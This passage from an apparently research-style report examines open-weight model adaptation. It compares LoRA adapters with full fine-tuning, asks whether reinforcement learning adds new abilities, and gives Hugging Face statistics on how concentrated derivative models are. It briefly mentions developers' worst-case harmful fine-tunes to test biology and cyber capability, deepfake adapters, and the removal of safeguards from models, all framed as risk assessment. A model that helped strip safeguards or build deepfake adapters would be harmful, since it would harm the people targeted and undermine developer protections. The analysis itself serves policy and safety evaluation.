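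The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares the gradual build-up of risk across releases to the story of a frog in slowly heating water. It recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable and then measuring each release against that fixed limit. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A fixed limit would stop small increases from adding up unchecked, but it would be politically difficult. Whoever reached it first would have to withhold a model only slightly more dangerous than those already public, while competitors might ignore the limit.

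### Who should have which duties

Supporters of openness worry more about the duties. Training a small adapter can cost $22, and a single day of professional safety testing would cost many times that. Large companies could pay for the testing, but hobbyists and small language communities might give up. Kapoor and colleagues also object to holding the original developer responsible for everything people do with its model, because the developer can neither see nor stop most of it. They suggest that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they are leaving to others.

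One way to protect hobbyists is to base duties on a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier for this reason, and EU law gives people who modify a model new duties only if the changes are significant. But a limit based on abilities would exempt nearly all deepfake adapters, which people make from fairly small image models. Exempting occasional makers would not work either, because many deepfake uploaders on Civitai had shared just one model.

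Bans and testing requirements place different burdens on people who make adapters. A ban on adapters made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent places no burden on someone training an adapter for te reo Māori. Requiring the makers of both kinds of adapter to test whether their adapters help with biological weapons would burden them without preventing much harm. Testing requirements make more sense for developers of powerful base models and for well-funded teams that substantially extend them.

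Bans still need enforcement, and a criminal can ignore a ban as easily as a licence. Several people may also contribute to a harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is not clear who should be accountable if one person removes a model's safeguards, a second merges it with another model and a third uses the result in a crime.

### Five questions that divide the three views

Supporters of openness, supporters of tighter control and those who would judge each release separately disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of independence. They also disagree on five questions that evidence can help answer:

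- What do adapters add? If they mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has, its developer can predict most of the risk before release. If they teach dangerous new abilities, tests of the base model will miss more of it.
- Who gains influence? Open adaptation could spread power among many small groups, or increase the power of the few companies whose models and platforms those groups depend on.
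- Do safeguards survive? A developer could publish a capable model more safely if its protections remained after other people had adapted it.
- Can anyone trace the changes? Assigning responsibility along the chain requires knowing which model someone started from and who modified it.
- Can rules reach the people who modify models? If licences, hosting platforms and laws can influence enough of them, governments can act after a release. If not, the decision to publish the weights matters much more.

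## Do adapters add new abilities or bring out what the base model already has?

A language model can fail a chemistry question because it never learned the chemistry, or because it stops too early, picks a poor method or writes the right answer in an unusable form. Researchers call it elicitation when training fixes only the latter problems, since this brings out an ability the base model already has. Teaching the model the missing chemistry adds a new ability.

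If adapters only bring out abilities the base model already has, the developer's choices of training data and model size limit what other people can spread. If adapters can also teach new abilities, the risk depends more on who has suitable training examples.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

An adapter changes far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does, so it might learn less from the same data. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. They trained it either on billions of tokens of raw text, as in pretraining, or on a much smaller set of questions with answers. They then tested it on short Python programs or grade-school maths. The best scores were:

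| Training data | Tokens in the dataset | Rank-256 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw maths text | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Adapters trained on raw text did worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well as the best adapter did on 20 billion. When trained on questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning, but smaller adapters sometimes did worse. After four passes over the coding examples, a rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% and a rank-64 adapter scored 41.7%.

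Adapters also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on tests of common sense and basic science, while the model with a rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7%. After training on maths, the two scored almost the same.

Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning changes a matrix in only a few independent directions (a low rank). Biderman and colleagues measured the changes that full fine-tuning made and found ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters, so the guess does not describe full fine-tuning on harder tasks. A lower-rank change may still work as well, as the rank-256 results on questions and answers suggest.

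The later, broader comparison by Thinking Machines tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. The adapters matched full fine-tuning until the dataset exceeded their capacity. Learning then slowed but did not stop at a fixed ceiling.

These results depended on a few settings. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which let the model combine information from different parts of the text. Most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward one with 240 million, so an adapter's placement mattered more than its size. Adapters also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and their performance suffered more when each training step used a large batch of examples.

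Biderman and colleagues had already adapted all the layers and tuned the learning rate, so poor settings probably don't explain their results on raw text. Thinking Machines agrees that adapters do worse when training resembles pretraining.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines uses two figures to reason about when an adapter will be too small. Earlier research with artificial facts found that a neural network can store about two bits of information per weight after long training. Ordinary text contains roughly one bit per token that a language model cannot already predict.

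They roughly predict the results of the 2024 experiments. A rank-256 adapter on every large matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store 1.3 billion bits. The questions and answers contain about 0.1 billion bits, which fits easily, but the raw code contains about 20 billion, roughly 15 times what the adapter can hold.

The estimate is crude, because a model would need one bit per token to memorise the text but less to learn general patterns. Capacity is also not the only constraint. A rank-64 adapter can store about 320 million bits, several times more than the coding questions and answers contain, yet it scored well below full fine-tuning.

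Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In the common methods, called policy gradient methods, the argument goes as follows:

1. A checker marks each of the model's attempts at a problem right or wrong.
2. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive for better attempts and negative for worse ones.
3. The trainer multiplies the advantage by S, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. The product is the update.
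4. S depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so it contains no new information about which answers the checker accepts. All of that information comes from the advantage.
5. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. For a right-or-wrong reward this is about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

In ordinary training, a worked solution of a thousand tokens can provide about a thousand bits of information, while an attempt of the same length in reinforcement learning provides about one bit. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that much information.

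The experiments matched the calculation. Rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of maths problems. On a larger and harder set, models trained with either method learned to backtrack and check their own work. Using a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face repeated Thinking Machines' comparison and found that a rank-1 adapter earned about the same reward as full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

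Thinking Machines also predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025 trained on 5.3 million attempts. The one-bit limit applies only to methods that learn from a single reward at the end of an attempt. A method that also trained the model to predict the results of its actions could learn more from each attempt.

Forty kilobytes is about the size of a 7,000-word essay, which is too small to contain a course in mathematics. Most of what the model knows after such training must therefore come from the base model. But a few bits may be enough to specify a new way of combining skills the base model already has, so we cannot tell from the size alone whether the trained model can solve problems the base model could not.

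### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Researchers have argued about this question since 2025. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average over many problems is called pass@k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has probably made existing solutions more likely without increasing the number of problems the model can solve.

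*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained for maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

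Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Many of the models in this dispute had all their weights trained, but the results probably apply to adapters too, because adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths. A short run raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format changed much less. They then strengthened a few of the base model's internal signals, mostly ones connected with formatting, without further training. The base model then scored 19.2%, about the same as the trained model.

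Longer training had a larger effect, raising correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. But in a separate test on a maths model, training appeared to fix 29 problems, all of which the base model could already solve when given up to 64 tries.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested rank-64 adapters directly. The researchers invented an arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first taught separate copies of the model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random.

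During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copy that could only work forwards levelled off at about 60% and the one that could only work backwards at about 50%. The copy that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear, so what the model had learned earlier limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

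Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also conclude that such training only makes good solutions more likely. They tested a model with about a billion weights at 13 training checkpoints. Its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. The model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts, which supports their conclusion, but the small rise at 256 attempts fits it less well.

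#### Gains that the average hides

A model can gain the ability to solve some problems while its pass@256 stays flat or falls, if it also loses the ability to solve others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning newly solved 5.4% of problems but lost 6.3% that the base model could solve.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why the losses can be larger. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, since 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can make it stop solving other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the training data, average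 accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no correct answers in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a negative reward, so the model could learn to avoid them even without a right answer to imitate.

The gains were uneven, though. The final method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, a difference of three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the score changed by less than half a percentage point. The label "unsolvable" is also uncertain, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

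#### Combining old skills

Some of the best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine familiar steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models can learn new skills this way. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result with invented symbols, where the researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

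Larger models also improve at longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked maths problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the base models could have solved the chains with enough tries.

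Training a model on each skill separately is less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 operations and then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. This never improved pass@128 on problems in the original range. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones.

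The models also needed some earlier exposure to the problem's context. When the researchers set the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar context, reinforcement learning failed if that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1%. These models had only 100 million weights, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. But the other studies fit the same general pattern, in which reinforcement learning can slightly extend what a model can do if the model already has some relevant ability.

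#### A few examples from a stronger teacher

As with the harness adapters, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model nothing about a problem if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues got around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They first trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. They repeated this for three rounds.

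Across five models, pass@256 on maths problems averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models' scores, compared with 0.5 points below them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, could add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

Training on a stronger model's solutions weakens the base developer's control more than reinforcement learning alone does, because anyone with access to a stronger model can ask it for solutions. It also affects how a developer should test a model before release. Sampling the base model hundreds of times gives a reasonable idea of what reinforcement learning could later make reliable. In the office-task experiment by Microsoft and Hugging Face, for example, training greatly increased the number of tasks the model solved every time, but not the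 number it solved at least once. Sampling is much less useful for predicting what a derivative could learn from a stronger model.

### Do a model's scores follow its ancestors?

If derivatives inherit most of their abilities, their test scores should resemble those of the models they came from. Controlled experiments cover only a few models, but *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) checked this with 2,934 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Its simplest method predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly by averaging the results of the most closely related models, such as the one it was fine-tuned from.

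Among 18 derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61 for multi-step reasoning and 0.43 for specialised science, but only 0.18 for following instructions. Tamura and colleagues conclude that the derivatives' knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent model's, while instruction-following changes much more. One would expect this if fine-tuning mainly affects how a model responds.

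The contrast almost disappeared in a test on 200 models from many families, where the correlations were 0.38 for multi-step reasoning, 0.48 for science and 0.37 for following instructions. This larger test gives better evidence that ancestry matters in general. A method that combined ancestry with patterns in the models' answers reached an overall correlation of 0.58, versus 0.26 for one that used size, architecture and model type. But two models in the same family can have similar scores simply because they share a pretrained model, so the correlations don't measure how much each derivative improved.

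*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) used leaderboard data up to mid-2024 to measure how much fine-tunes improved on the original models. Within days of Llama 3 8B's release, a fine-tune had raised its average score on six benchmarks by more than 10%. Fine-tunes of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama and of Mistral 7B eventually scored about 15% higher than the originals. Progress usually slowed after about a month. Microsoft's Phi-3 hardly improved, perhaps because Microsoft had already optimised it thoroughly.

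These figures probably overstate what a typical fine-tune adds, because they track the best result among many attempts and some makers may have trained on questions similar to the public tests. They also come from an earlier generation of models. Still, the early burst followed by a slowdown looks more like people finding abilities a model already had than steadily adding new ones.

### Worst-case tests of dangerous abilities

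Mathematics benchmarks are an imperfect guide to a model's ability in biology or hacking. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its harmful fine-tunes of gpt-oss did worse in biology and cybersecurity than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the company's threshold for high capability in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

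OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who make adapters, so their result is stronger evidence than a failed attempt by hobbyists would be. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion from its harmful fine-tunes of Inkling.

Both companies compared their modified models with other models, which is the right way to assess marginal risk. This is less useful for deciding whether fine-tuning brought out existing abilities or taught new ones, because a model could gain a great deal from fine-tuning and still score below o3.

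### What spreads easily and what does not

Format and style are the easiest to spread by adapter, because the base model can already write in many ways and the adapter only has to make one of them more likely. Tool use is nearly as easy when the model has the underlying skill, as Hugging Face's harness adapters suggest. Narrow skills, such as solving one kind of maths problem or writing one kind of database query, also fit in small adapters if the base model sometimes succeeds or someone can supply good examples.

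Adapters can also easily spread small amounts of new information. An adapter can teach an image model the face of a private person who was not in its training data, because the model can already draw people. Deepfake adapters therefore add information the base model lacked, and its developer could not have prevented them just by leaving that person's photographs out of the training data.

Large bodies of knowledge are much harder to add with an adapter. By the rough figures above, storing everything in 10 billion tokens of specialist text would take about 5 billion parameters, more than half as many as in an 8-billion-parameter model. The adapter would no longer be a small file, and the model would probably learn more from the same text with full fine-tuning. At Tinker's listed price for Qwen3-8B, one pass over that text would cost about $4,400. A small company could afford this, so collecting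 the text may be harder than paying for the training.

The base developer's choices therefore limit the spread of broad expertise much more than the spread of narrow skills. A short set of dangerous instructions would fit in even the smallest adapter, but anyone who had those instructions could share them as text. An adapter is more dangerous when the base model has enough expertise in the subject to fill in missing steps, correct mistakes and adapt the instructions to a new situation. Whether filtering the training data can remove that expertise is a separate question about safeguards.

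## Does the ecosystem spread influence or concentrate it?

People have published hundreds of thousands of adapters and fine-tunes, most of them based on models from a few developers. Cheap adaptation therefore lets many people change what a model does, but most of them still depend on those developers' models. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from and the platform counts downloads.

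### What people build, and on which models

By mid-2026, Hugging Face listed 134,553 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 70% of which were adapters. Adapters made up 97% of the derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators.

| Developer of the base models | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Adapters as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 70% |
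| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 52% |
| Meta (two accounts) | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 28% |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 97% |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 22% |
| Stability AI | 12,939 | 10,760 | 1,950 | 83% |

Most of the rest are quantized copies. Across the 20 accounts whose models have the most derivatives, adapters make up 53% of the total. These figures include no merges, although people publish them, so some derivatives must be missing or miscategorized.

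The derivatives come from a much smaller number of base models. Qwen's come from 271 models, an average of about 500 derivatives each, and Black Forest Labs' come from 17, an average of about 2,300 each.

The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 and put the growth at 180 to 210 a day. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report (Reynolds, 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*), the total was more than 170,000 by 30 November, which fits that pace.

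Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high. The Qwen team claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in August, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). The team may have counted derivatives on other platforms, or ones whose makers did not name the base model.

### Wide families with few generations

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each derivative to its parent. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members in five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only 2 of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

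Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations, but most model families were wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. The parent was itself recorded as a fine-tune of another model in only 40,922 of them (21%).

They also counted 119.8 million pairs of siblings, or fine-tunes of the same parent. Each pair involves two models, so the average fine-tune had about 1,250 siblings (2 × 119.8 million ÷ 191,072). If every parent had ten fine-tunes, each fine-tune would have nine siblings. Most fine-tunes therefore belong to a few very large families.

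The ten largest families grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This resembles the leaderboard results in the previous section, where fine-tunes improved quickly after a release and then levelled off.

The map leaves out relationships that uploaders did not record. It also treats each size of a model as the start of a separate family, so two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated. Influence is therefore more concentrated among companies than the family sizes suggest.

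### Why siblings look more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions, which list details such as licence, languages, task and software library. They counted the terms in each description, gave more weight to rare ones, and scored how closely two descriptions matched. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent.

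Random changes would have the opposite effect. If each fine-tune kept 80% of its parent's entries and changed a random 20%, two siblings would share only about 64% of their entries (0.8 × 0.8). But if both changed the same 20% in the same way, they would share 80% with the parent and 100% with each other.

Many of the changes were shared in this way. Base models often listed many languages, while their fine-tunes listed one or a few, usually including English. Derivatives' descriptions were about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives had a description containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licences also changed in consistent directions.

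Part of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the same fields for every user. The comparison also covers labels rather than weights, so two siblings with identical labels may have been trained on very different examples. Tamura and colleagues found that derivatives' knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the parent's. The result is better evidence about the habits of people who make fine-tunes than about what the models can do.

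The drift towards English still matters for the argument that open models serve neglected languages. Of the models that list any language, more than 75% list English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4%. Cheap adaptation makes it possible to build a model for a small language, but most people use it for English. (A derivative whose maker lists only English may still know the parent's other languages.)

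### From companies to individuals

Counting derivatives gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a popular model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead analyzed downloads, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

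For a closer look, they took the 200 most downloaded models of every week. These came to 2,875 different models and 49.6% of downloads. Paid annotators recorded details such as each model's training methods and whether its training data was public. The downloads divided as follows:

| Who published the model | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
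| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Most of the shift happened in 2023, after Stable Diffusion came out and people began sharing adapters and other variations on it. The share of unaffiliated users has hardly changed since 2024.

Some of these users had more influence than others. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the whole period, unaffiliated users had 38.7% of all downloads. Two of them, Bingsu and lllyasviel, together had 10% of all downloads, or about a quarter of the unaffiliated users' share.

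The result also depends on who gets credit when someone downloads a derivative. If a hobbyist quantizes a Meta model, the download could count for the hobbyist or for Meta. When Longpre and colleagues credited the original developer, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than 50%. This is good evidence that influence did spread, at least for a while, and that the change was not just more people re-uploading the same companies' models.

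In 2025 concentration began to rise again. Between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads of models less than a year old. Chinese developers as a whole had 17.1%, and American developers had 15.8%.

Adapters make up a much smaller share of downloads than of derivative models. In the sample of popular models, those made with adapters or similar methods had 8.8% of downloads in 2025, up from 0.7% in 2022 and earlier. The sample leaves out less popular models, where adapters may have a larger share because many serve only a small group.

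### Successive leaders among language models

The return to concentration has gone much further among language models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, along with the new derivatives people made from them each month. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format.

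Mistral's models were the most popular at first, with 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the market shares. It is 0.1 for ten equal competitors and 1 for a monopoly. Qwen's 69% share alone contributes 0.48, so the market for base language models is highly concentrated whatever the other developers' shares are.

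The 69% figure covers only new derivatives of language models in a single month. In the mid-2026 figures, which include image and speech models and go back years, Qwen has 32% of the derivatives of the top 20 accounts. Some spam also got through the filter for the monthly series, and Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to it.

They campaign for more investment in American open models, so they have a reason to emphasise China's lead, which also worries some American politicians. But other data also suggest that China leads. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantized copies or other conversions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report.

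The lead has changed twice in a little over two years, so a dominant base developer can lose its position quickly. Switching to another base model is cheap when retraining an adapter costs only a few dollars. But only an organisation that can pay for pretraining can become the next leader. Individuals can choose among the available base models but can do little to add new ones.

### Most models have hardly any users

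By August 2026 Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Downloads are less concentrated than the 1.5% figure suggests, since 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 models. The percentage is so small partly because uploading is free and people rarely delete failed experiments. Suppose 100 models have equal numbers of downloads, and users then upload 900 more that get none. The share of models that receive all the downloads falls from 100% to 10%, although downloads are still split equally among the original 100. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0 to 0.9. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 0.01, because a model with no downloads adds nothing to it.

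Leaving out the unused models is more informative. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 500 had 79.1%. This distribution is still very unequal, but it allows for hundreds of widely used models.

Many of these are not the models that people argue about. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Where model size is known, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. The 99.2% figure therefore provides little evidence about the influence of companies like Alibaba,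 and the shares of new derivatives are much more relevant.

The number of models also overstates how many people take part. One person can upload hundreds, and software can upload them automatically. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, as 凤凰网 reports. (A repository can hold a model, a dataset or an application.)

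### What a base developer decides for others

Alibaba has no direct control over the 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, but it influences them through choices it made before release. Other people pass those choices on, often without thinking about them.

Some of these choices concern model size. People with modest hardware need a model that fits on it, so they naturally start with a developer that offers several small ones. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI.

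Others concern behaviour, such as a model's usual tone, the length of its answers, and how it treats politically sensitive subjects. Someone who trains an adapter to handle insurance claims may never notice the model's account of a disputed historical event, because the training examples don't cover it. Anyone who does notice can train the model to respond differently, so this influence is weaker than control over a hosted service.

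Language coverage is harder to change. Fine-tuning can easily specialise a multilingual model in English, but teaching it a language almost absent from its pretraining takes far more text and may exceed what a small adapter can hold. The base model's developer therefore largely decides which languages are easy to build for.

Derivatives can also inherit flaws, which matters most when many organisations rely on the same base model. Suppose ten banks use AI to detect fraud, and each system has a 5% chance of missing a new scam. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 trillion. If they all inherited the same flaw from one base model, that chance could be as high as 5%. Real systems would fall in between, because each bank trains on its own data and uses other checks.

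Finding the cause of such a flaw has become harder. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025.

### What repackagers decide

Instead of downloading a model from its developer, many people get a copy that someone else has quantized or converted to work with a particular program. Three accounts that upload such copies are lmstudio-community, which serves a desktop program for running language models; comfy, which serves an image-making program; and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers. Longpre and colleagues found that these accounts together had more than 22% of recent downloads. The lmstudio-community account alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined when each download is credited to the account that uploaded the file.

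Repackagers have become more important as models have grown. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights in 2025, up from 827 million in 2023. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority of downloads, those of very large models, pulled up the average. Few users could run these models without compression.

A repackager chooses which models to convert, how soon, and at what precision. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 27 GB at eight bits per weight, which is too much for a 24 GB gaming card. At four bits, it takes up about 13.5 GB. If the repackager offers only the four-bit version, users get a model that fits but may be less accurate. The repackager may also set the prompt format. If the format is wrong, the model will give worse answers, and users may blame the original developer.

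Developers leave much of this work to volunteers and small companies. 华尔街见闻 reports that few of the ten largest model families have official versions in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as those of Google's Gemma. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of GGUF repositories rose by 464%, while the total number of models rose by 21.5%.

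Some accounts that repackage models also supply the starting point for further training. Unsloth, which publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to the summer report that Constellation Research quotes. Many of Unsloth's models are copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, so some derivatives that appear to descend from Unsloth extend Alibaba's influence.

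Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud providers, because both turn advanced models into something people can use. The comparison probably exaggerates repackagers' power. A cloud provider owns expensive data centres that few competitors can match, while quantizing a model takes only free software and modest hardware. If lmstudio-community stopped work or began making poor copies, someone else could replace most of its copies within days. Its influence depends on users' trust and on its place in the software they already have.

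### What download counts cannot show

A download is a request for a file, and is only loosely related to how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, and an automated test can download the same model every day without anyone reading its output. For example, vLLM's tests regularly fetch OPT-125M, a small model from 2022 that few people still use.

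Longpre and colleagues tried to remove such traffic from many of their results by counting only downloads in a model's first year. This excludes most automatic downloads of old models, but it also excludes real use by people who keep using a model after its first year. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, and nobody can tell from that number how many came from working search systems and how many from forgotten scripts.

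Measures of use can give very different results from download counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, counts the tokens they process. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although Llama was still second in total downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within about a month of its release, though it made up little of the download figures. OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, and its data covers only the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's "zero" means that its models had dropped off that list.

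Popularity on the site is no better a guide. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026. Download totals are also uncertain, since press accounts of the same summer report disagree on Qwen's figure, with some giving 2.045 billion and others more than 3 billion.

All of these counts also miss models shared on other platforms, such as Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake adapters in Hawkins and colleagues' study, and ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform. They miss private models too. A hospital that trains an adapter on its own records and uses it every day may appear in the data as a single download of the base model.

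## Do a base model's safeguards survive adaptation?

A derivative can inherit the safeguards that a developer builds into the base model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of suitable answers. Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it.

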